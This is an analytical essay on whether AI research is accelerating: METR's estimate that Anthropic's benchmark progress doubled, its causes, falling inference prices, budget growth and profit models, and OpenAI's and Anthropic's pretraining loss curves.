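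Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's 95% interval was 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR's broader estimate was that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, though it said that 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising.

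METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration in Anthropic's benchmark progress. It guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up, but thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) adds that METR had no decisive evidence about AI's role and that Anthropic's staff disagreed about it. AI systems had not yet made highly significant contributions on their own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers saw early signs that they soon might.

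Readers can't check most of the reasoning. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, saying the information could help competitors. METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divides compute between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic cancelled the check before METR had reached a conclusion. The 80% figure is a judgement by people who saw data that outsiders can't see, unlike the 1.9, which is a measurement with a published interval.

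Even the measurement can be explained in more than one way. dprkay redrew the chart in different ways and found that it also fits a one-time jump with the first of Anthropic's large Mythos models, combined with a slope 1.6 to 1.7 times as steep as before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could suggest a jump without lasting acceleration, but argues that the unreleased models in METR's chart rule this out. Those models don't rule out dprkay's combination of a jump and a smaller acceleration.

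### How much extra research would a doubling take?

If AI research labour did cause the doubling, there must be a great deal of it. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how much there is. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

Cotra's first step is that growth in training compute did not speed up. Suppose training compute grows fourfold a year while better methods cut the compute needed sixfold, as Ho and colleagues estimated. In natural logarithms, the two growth rates are 1.39 and 1.79, which add up to 3.18. To double that total to 6.36 without faster growth in compute, the rate for methods has to rise to 4.97, or 2.8 times its old value. Cotra's range is 2 to 3 times.

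If labour and experiment compute each have a weight of one half, and AI increases only the labour, labour has to rise 4- to 9-fold (the square of 2 to 3). Faster progress also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so labour has to keep growing faster just to maintain the new pace. Cotra estimates roughly a tenfold increase, with wide uncertainty.

If ten times the labour produced only twice the progress, research productivity would have fallen by about four fifths. Treating this fall as evidence that ideas are getting harder to find would be circular, because Cotra's calculation assumes that labour has diminishing returns. She notes that the tenfold figure is close to the 12-fold gain that some Anthropic employees report, but those reports come from informal Slack polls, which METR gave limited weight because the respondents had put little thought into them.

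Her argument is more useful as a warning about what we can infer from the speed-up. A company could get far more work from its AI systems every month and see only a modest change in how fast its models improve. Even if the models improved twice as fast, that wouldn't be a sign that diminishing returns had gone away.

### A late start on reinforcement learning?

*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a commentator's discussion thread that began in 2024, offers a simpler explanation for Anthropic's acceleration, which is that OpenAI and Anthropic each sped up once, by a factor of about two, at different times. OpenAI's scores on the public ECI began to rise about twice as fast when it introduced reasoning models in 2024. Anthropic's acceleration came in late 2025, was about the same size and is visible in public data.

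People usually attribute OpenAI's acceleration to large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. Nobody credited AI agents, because the agents of 2024 were too weak. nostalgebraist asks why the same cause wouldn't explain Anthropic's acceleration a year later.

When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4, as we would expect if OpenAI had already sped up during METR's baseline period. METR suggests other explanations, such as Anthropic's earlier scores being too low or its models being less tuned to benchmarks than those of its rivals.

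METR's finding about training compute doesn't settle the matter either, because a company can hold the growth of its total training compute steady while moving a larger share into reinforcement learning, where gains initially took little compute. dprkay suspects this share is now so high that it may be impossible to double again.

There are also reasons to doubt that reinforcement learning explains the whole speed-up. Anthropic was already benefiting from it before October 2025, as the gains of Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed, so nostalgebraist's explanation requires a later and much larger expansion. METR's team saw internal data on reinforcement learning and on training compute in each area, and still attributed most of the current speed-up to AI.

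The late-2025 acceleration could easily have come from reinforcement learning, especially as METR also suspects causes other than AI for that period. The pace in October 2026 is harder to explain without relying on METR's judgement. Future models should help show whether the cause was reinforcement learning or AI labour. If it was reinforcement learning, Anthropic's scores should keep rising at roughly their present rate or more slowly. If it was AI labour, they should rise faster as the models improve, and OpenAI should see a second acceleration of its own.

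### From salaries to chips

AI research labour lets a company expand its research without waiting to hire people, but it consumes inference compute. The median OpenAI researcher's inference use of $2,400 a day at list prices comes to $600,000 over a year of 250 working days, or $60,000 if the real cost is a tenth of the list price. For a researcher at the 90th percentile in August, the annual cost at a tenth of list price is about $190,000, and three more doublings would bring it to $1.5 million. dprkay expects that OpenAI could afford only a few more doublings, although researchers could find ways to use fewer tokens.

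So far, AI labour has shifted much of the dependence on rising spending from staff to compute. It would end that dependence only if AI systems could keep improving methods on a fixed stock of chips, which is Davidson's condition. The estimates of r are too close to 1, and too uncertain, to show whether AI systems could do this.

Mowshowitz concludes from METR's report that no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns observed so far would prevent further acceleration. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks and was still adding compute during the assessment. The Decoder reports that even in Anthropic's scenario of full self-improvement, compute still limits the pace.

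A company can increase its compute faster than the world's supply grows only by taking a larger share of that supply. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI has 10% to 15% of the total, so its compute could outgrow world supply by a factor of at most seven to ten, and only if every other user gave up its chips. After that, its compute could grow no faster than the world's.

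## Spending, prices and what a fixed budget buys

The price of any ability that AI models already have falls very quickly, yet companies spend more every year to develop the next one. These two trends are compatible. Suppose each step up in ability costs ten times as much as the step below it, and the cost of every step falls tenfold a year. A step that costs $1 million today will cost $100,000 next year, and the cost of the step above it will fall from $10 million to $1 million. A customer who spends $1 million every year can therefore move up one step a year, but moving up two would require a budget that grows tenfold a year.

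### The price of an existing ability

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracks the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill. That price fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a model in OpenAI's o3 series could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science, for about 30 cents a question. Just under 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

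In that example, the price fell about 80-fold a year, far above the average. Roodman and Bye find that the price of a newly reached score falls 75-fold a year at first but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies can charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up. If so, part of the early drop comes from shrinking profit margins, and the later rate may better reflect how fast the technology itself is improving.

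Other estimates vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds a fall of 5- to 10-fold a year. It also cites another estimate, in which the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test and 3.2-fold on another. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives a range of 9- to 900-fold.

The cost of a given result can also fall because newer models need fewer tokens to reach it. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) compares two OpenAI models that each solved about 27% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens, while GPT-5.2 needed only about 5 million that December. The total cost fell only about threefold, so each of GPT-5.2's tokens must have cost nearly three times as much. Someone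 tracking only the price per token would have wrongly concluded that the same performance had become more expensive.

A reader of Roodman and Bye's article objected that AI companies lose money, so investors may be subsidising the low prices. Anthropic, for example, had expenses of about $9.7 billion and revenue of $4.5 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI, so it would have needed about 2.2 times as much revenue to break even. If prices covered all costs at first but fell short by this factor two years later, a 169-fold fall in prices over those two years would correspond to a 78-fold fall in costs. Costs would still have fallen about ninefold a year, so subsidies of this size can't explain most of the decline in prices.

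Another reader pointed out that a benchmark score isn't the same as finished work. Someone who uses an AI agent for a real project also pays for failed attempts, the software around the model and a person to check the result. Those costs probably fall more slowly than 13-fold a year, although nobody seems to have measured them as carefully.

### The cost of the next ability

Spending at the frontier, by contrast, has risen. Josh You (2026), in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, estimates that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of close to $40 billion. OpenAI's compute spending has grown about threefold a year.

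These totals overstate how fast the cost of developing a new model is rising, because they include the compute that serves customers. If twice as many people use the same model, a company needs more chips even if research has become no harder. According to Epoch AI's breakdown, training compute accounted for $4.1 billion of Anthropic's $9.7 billion in expenses in 2025. Individual training runs may have grown even more slowly, since Kaplan reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP.

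Dollars are also an imperfect measure of compute. Chips improve, so the same money usually buys more operations each year, but in a shortage a company may have to pay extra. According to TMTPost's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026), a report on Anthropic's filing, $5 billion of the company's $9.9 billion third-quarter spending on compute and infrastructure was for short-term capacity, which cost considerably more than the same capacity under multi-year contracts.

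Ord worries about the cost of running AI agents on new models after companies have trained them. He looks at the hourly cost, which is the cost of running an agent on a task divided by the hours a skilled person would need for it. Suppose a task twice as long costs three times as much to run. The hourly cost then rises by half with each doubling of the time horizon. After five doublings, the agent can handle tasks 32 times as long, but each one costs 243 times as much, and a person might be cheaper.

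Epoch AI replies that this burden may not last. Ord compared only models that were the best available at release, so his comparison leaves out how much cheaper the same tasks become later. If an AI system can first build a complex piece of software for $50,000, and costs fall tenfold a year, the same job costs $5,000 a year later and $500 the year after. Developers cut costs through distillation, more concise reasoning and better chips.

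Epoch AI describes a customer with a fixed task, who can wait until it becomes affordable, while Ord describes one who always wants the longest task that AI can do and so pays the frontier price every time. Epoch AI concedes that costs may fall more slowly in future, because a model below some minimum size may never become a capable general agent, and because distilled models tend to be more brittle than their benchmark scores suggest.

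### A fixed budget against a growing one

In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Gundlach and colleagues ask how far a developer on a fixed budget would fall behind one whose budget keeps growing. They use three yearly growth factors:

- Better hardware gives 1.4 times as much compute per dollar.
- Better algorithms make each operation worth 2.8 times as much.
- The growing developer spends 3.57 times as much money.

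The last figure is the historical fivefold growth in training compute divided by the 1.4 that hardware contributed. Effective compute grows 3.9-fold a year on a fixed budget (1.4 × 2.8) and 14-fold on the growing budget (5 × 2.8).

Both developers start with $1,000, which buys about 10²⁰ FLOP, and both follow the rounded Chinchilla curve, on which the reducible loss is 1070 · C^(−0.155). The difference between their losses after t years is

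**gap = 0.85 · (3.9^(−0.155t) − 14^(−0.155t))**

where 0.85 is the reducible loss they both start with.

| Year | Growing budget | Reducible loss, fixed budget | Reducible loss, growing budget | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 1 | $3,570 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.12 |
| 3 | $45,000 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 5 | $580,000 | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| 10 | $336 million | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
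| 20 | $113 trillion | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

The gap widens at first because the growing developer's loss falls by 34% a year, while that of the developer spending $1,000 a year falls by only 19%. After a few years, the growing developer has little reducible loss left, while the other still has plenty. Gundlach and colleagues set the derivative of the gap to zero and find that it peaks at 3.3 years. With the flatter exponent that researchers obtained before Chinchilla, the peak comes after roughly a decade.

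By year 20 the growing budget would be about as large as the yearly output of the world economy, so the full convergence in the last row depends on spending that nobody could afford. Real budgets would have to stop growing long before that, and the gap would then close sooner.

The gap closes faster for people who only want to use a model. The slowest price decline in an earlier Epoch AI study was ninefold a year, which Gundlach and colleagues take to mean that a fixed inference budget pays for a model nine times as large each year. Under the Chinchilla rule, a model nine times as large needs nine times as much text, and therefore 81 times the training compute. At that rate, the user can soon afford the best model available and gains nothing more by waiting.

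The evidence from real models is mixed. On MMLU-Pro, the best model's lead over models priced at $0.50 to $1 per million tokens has narrowed considerably. But when Gundlach and colleagues compared models by size instead of price, the gap seemed to stay constant or widen, and they call the result inconclusive. Cheaper models may also have caught up partly through distillation from expensive ones.

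### Measures without an upper limit

The developers in this model converge because loss has a floor. In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson and colleagues work out which other measures behave the same way. They call a measure "meek" if the gap in that measure between developers with exponentially growing budgets eventually shrinks to zero, and "mighty" if it does not.

Every measure with a maximum is meek, meaning that the gap between the leader and a developer with less compute eventually disappears. For a measure that has no maximum and grows reasonably smoothly, the gap provably disappears only if the measure grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. If compute after t periods is b^t, the logarithm of its logarithm is ln t + ln(ln b). On a measure that grows exactly this fast, two developers with different growth factors b stay a constant distance apart. The leader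 also stays ahead if the measure grows faster.

Very few useful measures grow that slowly. A score that rises with the logarithm of effective compute, as the ECI roughly does, grows faster. At 5 points for each tenfold increase in effective compute, the growing budget's lead in Gundlach and colleagues' example would widen by 2.8 points every year.

The two developers' time horizons diverge even faster. With Whitfill and colleagues' exponent of 0.454, the horizon would double every 6.9 months on the growing budget and every 13.4 months on the fixed one. If both developers start with a horizon of one hour, after five years the one with the growing budget would have a model that can handle tasks of about 400 hours, compared with about 22 hours for the other. The 6.9-month doubling time is very close to the seven months that METR observed between 2019 and 2025, which suggests that the growth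 factors are reasonable for that period.

Fogelson and colleagues use two software engineers to show how the choice of measure matters. One checks the code after every few hours of work and wants each piece to be correct. Her success rate can't exceed 100%, so she eventually has little reason to pay for the best model. The other wants to hand over the longest project possible, so he gains from every improvement. The same model, on the same kind of work, can therefore seem nearly as good as it needs to be when measured by success rate, but far from it when measured by project length.

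A single test can also yield both results. The share of wrong answers can't fall below zero, but the number of nines in a model's reliability (99%, 99.9%, 99.99%) has no upper limit. According to Fogelson and colleagues, that number rises steadily with the logarithm of compute. The extra nines matter a lot in a task of thousands of steps, but hardly at all in a short answer that a person will check anyway.

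Their theorems describe what happens given unlimited time, but the next five or ten years matter more to investors. After five years, a developer on a fixed budget can still be well behind in loss.

### If every budget stopped growing

The developer with $1,000 benefits from algorithms that much richer companies discover. If all budgets stopped growing, those companies would no longer expand their experiments, and the 2.8-fold yearly gain from algorithms would probably shrink.

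Progress would continue under a budget frozen in dollars, because the same money buys more compute each year as hardware improves. If companies keep dividing their money between training and experiments in the same way, experiment compute grows 1.4-fold a year. With λ/β at 0.95, the idea production function then implies that methods improve by a factor of 1.4^0.95, or about 1.38, each year in the long run. The table compares this with a more optimistic and a more pessimistic assumption. Its third column applies to any score that rises with the logarithm of effective compute.

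| Budgets and methods | Yearly growth in effective compute | Progress compared with growing budgets | Years to halve the reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budgets grow 3.57-fold a year | 14-fold | 100% | 1.7 |
| Budgets freeze, methods improve as before | 3.9-fold | 52% | 3.3 |
| Budgets freeze, methods slow with experiments | 1.9-fold | 25% | 6.8 |
| Budgets freeze, methods stop improving | 1.4-fold | 13% | 13 |

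The third row seems the most plausible of the frozen cases, although the slowdown would take a while to arrive, and companies that already have capable AI researchers might do better. On these assumptions, growing budgets account for about three quarters of recent progress, with roughly half coming directly from larger training runs and another quarter from paying for research that improves methods. With a fixed budget, effective compute would still grow about 700-fold in ten years.

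Even the 1.4-fold gain from hardware depends partly on spending. Chipmakers sustained Moore's law by greatly expanding research, which they fund by selling chips. If customers stopped increasing their orders, better chips might also arrive more slowly.

### Does the spending pay for itself?

A company can keep raising its budget if customers pay enough for each improvement. In the 2025 blog post *Three Observations*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, claimed that the value of linear gains in intelligence is "super-exponential". He therefore saw no reason why investment would soon stop growing exponentially.

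Suppose a model gains one point of intelligence whenever its developer spends ten times as much. If each point makes the model five times as valuable, costs outgrow value and the developer eventually has to stop, but if each point makes it twenty times as valuable, every increase in spending pays off. If value grows super-exponentially, this multiplier keeps rising and must eventually exceed ten. Altman's conclusion follows from his premise, but he gave little reason to believe the premise. Value to society also isn't the same as revenue. When competition cuts the price of an ability 13-fold in a year, most of its value goes to customers.

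Hao and Merrill (2026), in *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs*, replace the premise with an economic model. They observe that Altman has a clear agenda and that his claim about value isn't well defined. In their model, a company with no competitors chooses the number of parameters n, the number of training tokens d and the number of tokens it sells, s, to make the largest profit:

**price per token = ω · f(q) − δ · s**

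**quality q = the smaller of a · n^0.3 and b · d^0.3**

**cost = (6nd + 2ns) / E**

E is the number of operations a dollar buys, a and b measure how efficiently the model uses parameters and data, and ω and δ describe demand. The function f determines how much more customers will pay for higher quality. By default, f is the logarithm of quality, so each further gain in quality raises the price they will pay by less. In the most generous case, the price rises in proportion to quality.

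From these equations, Hao and Merrill derive upper bounds on how fast a profit-maximising company's training spending can grow. If hardware improves 1.37-fold a year and algorithms threefold, the bound is 4.11-fold a year in the default case and 7.59-fold in the generous case. (With their rounded inputs, the formula for the generous case gives 8.6.) Because training compute is growing about fivefold a year, they conclude that companies are increasing training too fast in the default case but not in the generous one.

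That comparison mixes units, because the bounds are in dollars and the fivefold growth is in compute. Fivefold growth in compute requires only 5 / 1.37 = 3.65-fold growth in spending, which is below both bounds.

However, the bounds may be too high, because Hao and Merrill assume that a threefold saving in compute raises both a and b by a factor of √3. If a model needs √3 times fewer parameters for the same quality, a has to rise by a factor of only (√3)^0.3, or about 1.18, because the formula raises n to the power of 0.3.

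| How price responds to quality | Published bound on yearly growth | Bound with a and b rising 1.18-fold | Actual growth in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 4.1-fold | 1.9-fold | 3.65-fold |
| Proportional | 7.6-fold | 2.9-fold | 3.65-fold |

With both corrections, spending grows too fast in either case, which strengthens Hao and Merrill's warning. They also find that companies have less incentive to spend if hardware stops improving. If companies run short of data, cheaper chips reduce the most profitable training budget, because the companies can't use the extra compute.

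The result depends heavily on demand, which nobody knows how to measure well. Hao and Merrill rule out the case Altman describes, in which price rises faster than quality. They also leave out competition and the possibility that better models speed up research. A company with rivals might train a larger model than a monopolist would, to keep its customers.

Revenue has so far grown about as fast as spending. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025 and rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) describes a case of the Jevons paradox, in which something gets cheaper and people use so much more of it that they spend more on it in total. If the price of a given ability falls 13-fold and spending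 on it still triples, people must be using 39 times as much.

More recent figures are less favourable. Anthropic's revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, but quarter-on-quarter growth slowed to 47% and the company returned to an operating loss, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. According to TMTPost, compute cost 58% of revenue, up from 48% a quarter earlier. Together, these figures imply that compute spending rose by almost 80% in three months. One quarter is too short to establish a trend, especially when expensive short-term contracts made up half of the compute bill. Anthropic's position is still much better than in 2025, when training compute alone cost about 90% of its revenue.

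### How much further can spending grow?

A company doesn't need all the money for its chips in advance. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) links nearly $50 billion of debt to a building programme that Anthropic announced when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. For the chips, investors committed $34.5 billion to a separate company that buys Google's processors and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's lease payments repay the debt. Broadcom, which benefits from the sale of these systems, promised to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying.

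Most of the debt with Broadcom's support pays 5.75% interest. The $4.5 billion without it pays 8.5%, partly because those lenders would also be repaid last. Some investors were thus willing to risk money directly on Anthropic's future, and Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute. That seems right for the near term, but borrowing only makes the limit depend on future revenue instead of current revenue. Nolan reports that Anthropic has about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. That is about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's pace.

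The size of the economy sets a firmer limit on spending growth. Axios expected the largest cloud companies to spend nearly $700 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, and Epoch AI puts AI capital spending at close to $1 trillion a year. If that total grew 3.57-fold a year, as training budgets have in Gundlach and colleagues' model, it would reach $45 trillion in three years, more than the annual output of the United States. A single company's spending can grow faster than the industry's for a while. OpenAI's compute budget is about $50 billion this year, three times last year's, but three more triplings would bring it to $1.35 trillion. Josh You estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter rises 2.5-fold a year, which is already slower than the growth in OpenAI's budget.

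A company that can't buy more chips could train each model for longer, but only up to a point. Suppose it wants to finish a model by a certain date and has to settle on its chips and methods when training begins. Starting earlier gives it more time but older chips and methods. If g is the yearly growth rate of effective compute, in natural logarithms, a run of L years provides effective compute proportional to

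**L · e^(−gL)**

which is highest when L = 1/g. With effective compute growing 14-fold a year, g is 2.64 and the best length is about four and a half months. Any longer run would lose to one that started later with better equipment. Companies that can add chips or change methods during training have reason to go on somewhat longer.

If budgets froze and effective compute grew only 1.9-fold a year, the best length for a training run would rise to about 18 months. The longer run would use four times as much chip time but start with chips and methods 14 months older. The net gain in effective compute would be about 1.9-fold, roughly the same as one year's growth on a frozen budget, and the company could get it only once.

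## Frontier trends when the growth of inputs changed

If rising spending is what sustains progress in deep learning, progress should slow in about the same proportion when spending grows more slowly. Testing this requires periods when the growth of an input changed, and two recent changes might serve as rough natural experiments. Worldwide sales of AI chips have grown much more slowly since 2024 than in 2023. OpenAI's base models barely improved for almost three years, then improved quickly from early 2026. Both cases are hard to interpret because other things changed at the same time.

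### Faster progress while chip sales slowed

On the ECI, the best models without built-in reasoning gained about 6 points a year between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024. This newer trend has been very steady. The best score rose by 14.8 points a year from OpenAI's o1-mini (136.6) to GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025 (155.1), and then by 15.0 points a year to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 (162.5).

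Growth in METR's time horizon also sped up. The horizon used to double every seven months, or grow 3.3-fold a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about an earlier METR update, gives a doubling time of about 3.5 months for recent models, or roughly tenfold growth a year. Kinniment and colleagues now report almost the same figure, 3.6 months, so the pace seems to have changed once and then stayed steady.

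Growth in chip sales, by contrast, slowed. Josh You estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In natural logarithms, the growth rate fell by about half, from 1.79 to 0.92. If chip sales were the input that mattered, ECI progress should have slowed from 6 points a year to about 3. Dividing the ECI's yearly gains by these growth rates, as in the accounting identity, gives 3.4 points per e-fold of chip sales before the change and 15 points after it.

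Growth in the time horizon is similarly hard to explain. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, where compute is the only input, compute must grow about 13-fold a year for the time horizon to double every 3.6 months, but OpenAI's spending on compute has grown only about threefold a year. Either a doubling of compute now lengthens the time horizon far more than it used to, or the models received some other input that these figures don't measure.

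There is good reason to doubt the figures, because chip sales measure new capacity, while researchers use all the chips that companies have bought so far. If annual sales growth dropped from sixfold to 2.5-fold at the start of 2024 and the older chips stayed in use, the total would still have grown 3.9-fold in 2024 and 2.9-fold in 2025, a much gentler slowdown. Companies also need time to install chips and train models on them.

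The slowdown in chip sales is a weak test of the theory, because the inputs most likely to have produced the new gains were probably growing faster than ever. A leading company can take a larger share of the world's chips, and because many of its chips serve customers, it can also move some of them to research. The computing it uses for reinforcement learning can grow even faster if it starts from almost nothing, as it did in 2024.

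### How widespread was the acceleration?

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight types of curve, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity on a finite date. The researchers fitted each curve to early data, checked its predictions for the following six months, and repeated this with one more observation each time. They did this for the ECI, the logarithm of the time horizon, an index of mathematics tests and an index from WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems.

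For the first three measures, the best forecasts came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so the data can't establish a precise growth rate.

Progress on WeirdML did not accelerate. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't aimed their reinforcement learning at conditions like these. The three measures that did accelerate consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers. If the return to compute in general had risen, we would expect progress on WeirdML to have accelerated too. The pattern fits better with companies putting a new input into certain skills. The evidence is thin because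 the WeirdML data cover only about a year before reasoning models.

Part of the acceleration in time horizons may come from using human time as the scale for task difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Among tasks that take humans about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for AI. Extending a time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

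Models could have crossed that easy stretch quickly without any change in inputs or returns. But this can't explain the pace since early 2025, because the leading models already had horizons of around 50 minutes by then. Horizons may also have grown faster than the published trend. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had stronger people time the harder tasks, but if METR did, the long tasks are really longer than it recorded.

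The estimated size of the break also depends on the method. An earlier Epoch AI analysis dated the change in the time-horizon trend to October 2024 and estimated an acceleration of only 40%, compared with the near doubling in METR's latest figures. The 2024 break in the ECI came mostly from OpenAI's models, as nostalgebraist showed. A change in worldwide chip supply would be an unlikely cause of an acceleration that reached OpenAI's main rival a year later.

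### OpenAI's pretraining record

The second natural experiment concerns pretraining alone. In November 2026, Pachocki published the loss of OpenAI's base models since GPT-3.5. OpenAI measured it on a fixed set of files from its own codebase that were not in the models' training data. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives several of the values, and Faisal's *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026) gives others. The last column converts each loss into the typical probability the model assigned to the correct next token.

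| Model | Loss | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| GPT-4o, o1 and o3 | 0.90 | 41% |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.88 | 42% |
| Model behind OpenAI's first groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

Cotra and Denain found the sevenfold acceleration, from 0.022 to 0.156 a year, by fitting two connected straight lines to these data, excluding an unreleased internal model. The lines meet in February 2026. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR has since given a range of four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend.

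The average of 0.022 a year is a little misleading, because the loss dropped early, stayed flat for a long time and then fell steeply. Most of the fall before 2026 came between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Mowshowitz notes that there was little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 also had similar losses, though OpenAI released them 14 months apart.

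How much extra input would the steep fall take? If the reducible loss shrinks with effective compute as on the Chinchilla curve, going from 0.90 to 0.76 multiplies effective compute by

**((0.90 − F) / (0.76 − F))^(1/0.155)**

where F is the irreducible loss on OpenAI's code. Nobody outside the company knows F, and the exponent comes from ordinary web text, so the table is only illustrative. Its last column assumes that effective compute grows 12-fold a year, as in the earlier estimate.

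| Assumed irreducible loss | Increase in effective compute | Time at 12-fold yearly growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 5.6-fold | 8 months |
| 0.5 | 16-fold | 13 months |
| 0.6 | 58-fold | 20 months |

OpenAI achieved the fall in well under a year. Ordinary growth in compute and methods would produce a fall this fast if the floor is low, but the fall was up to about twice as fast as that growth would produce if the floor is higher. On these numbers, the three flat years before the fall are more surprising than the fall itself, because the same growth in effective compute should have lowered the loss a great deal during those years.

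### Why did the loss start falling faster?

The forum commentator gw offers an explanation based on public information in *gw's Shortform* (2026). OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Around March 2026 it finished a model codenamed Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. By then OpenAI also had far more chips than it had used to train its previous base models. It could fix the problem, apply the accumulated research and then train several larger models in quick succession. Outsiders usually estimate that a very large training run takes three to four months, which fits gw's estimate of five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2. gw considers this explanation the null hypothesis and thinks METR should have included it in its analysis.

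The two parts of this explanation have different implications for returns. If larger runs caused most of the fall, the input to pretraining stayed flat and then jumped. The return per doubling of training compute could have been the same throughout, and loss should fall more slowly once runs are as large as the available chips allow. If the stored-up research mattered more, OpenAI had been paying for better methods since 2024 without using them in its base models. Research productivity would then look too low in the flat years and too high in 2026, so only an average over both periods would be informative.

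Researchers may also have discovered better pretraining methods in 2026 itself. If so, each unit of training compute achieves more, but whether research has become more productive depends on how much work the discoveries took. Pachocki thinks a similar wave of fundamental advances in pretraining could come as soon as 2027. Lorica (2026) adds in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that he expects AI to contribute to it.

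AI assistance is a less likely cause of the original bend. In March 2026, OpenAI's agents still failed at most research tasks that take a few hours, and any model released in February must have finished pretraining earlier. Agents could easily have contributed to the models released the following autumn. If so, OpenAI used much more research input to make that progress, and the gain per unit of research might well have fallen.

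The bend might also be partly an artefact, as Ord suspects. One of his objections is that OpenAI measures loss on code, and its recent models probably train on more code than the old ones did, which would make them improve faster on this test than on text in general. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* provides some evidence against this. He measured the losses of open models on code, web text and a mixture of other material, all published after the models' training data ended, and found that the three losses were strongly correlated. These results show that code is a reasonable test for open models, but we can't infer from them how OpenAI changed its training data.

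A change of tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, could have distorted the early part of the chart. OpenAI introduced a new one with GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the chart may not correct for it. If the new tokenizer splits the same code into 5% fewer tokens, each token carries more information, and a model that predicts the code as well as GPT-4 would have a loss of 0.96 instead of 0.91. GPT-4o's loss of 0.90 would then be a larger improvement than the chart shows. Correcting for this would show more progress in the flat years, but it wouldn't remove the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI had switched tokenizers again.

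OpenAI also admits that its test set is small. But every model was tested on the same files, so an unusually easy or hard selection would affect all of them and have less influence on the differences between them. If the bend is an artefact, it provides no evidence about returns.

### Anthropic's curve

Kaplan responded in December with Anthropic's own losses, from the first Claude model to its latest internal ones. The two companies use different test data and different units, so only the shapes of their loss curves can be compared. According to Techkoll, METR finds that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026 than before, but the speedup is less clear than OpenAI's. METR thinks this may be partly because OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026, while Anthropic's had kept declining.

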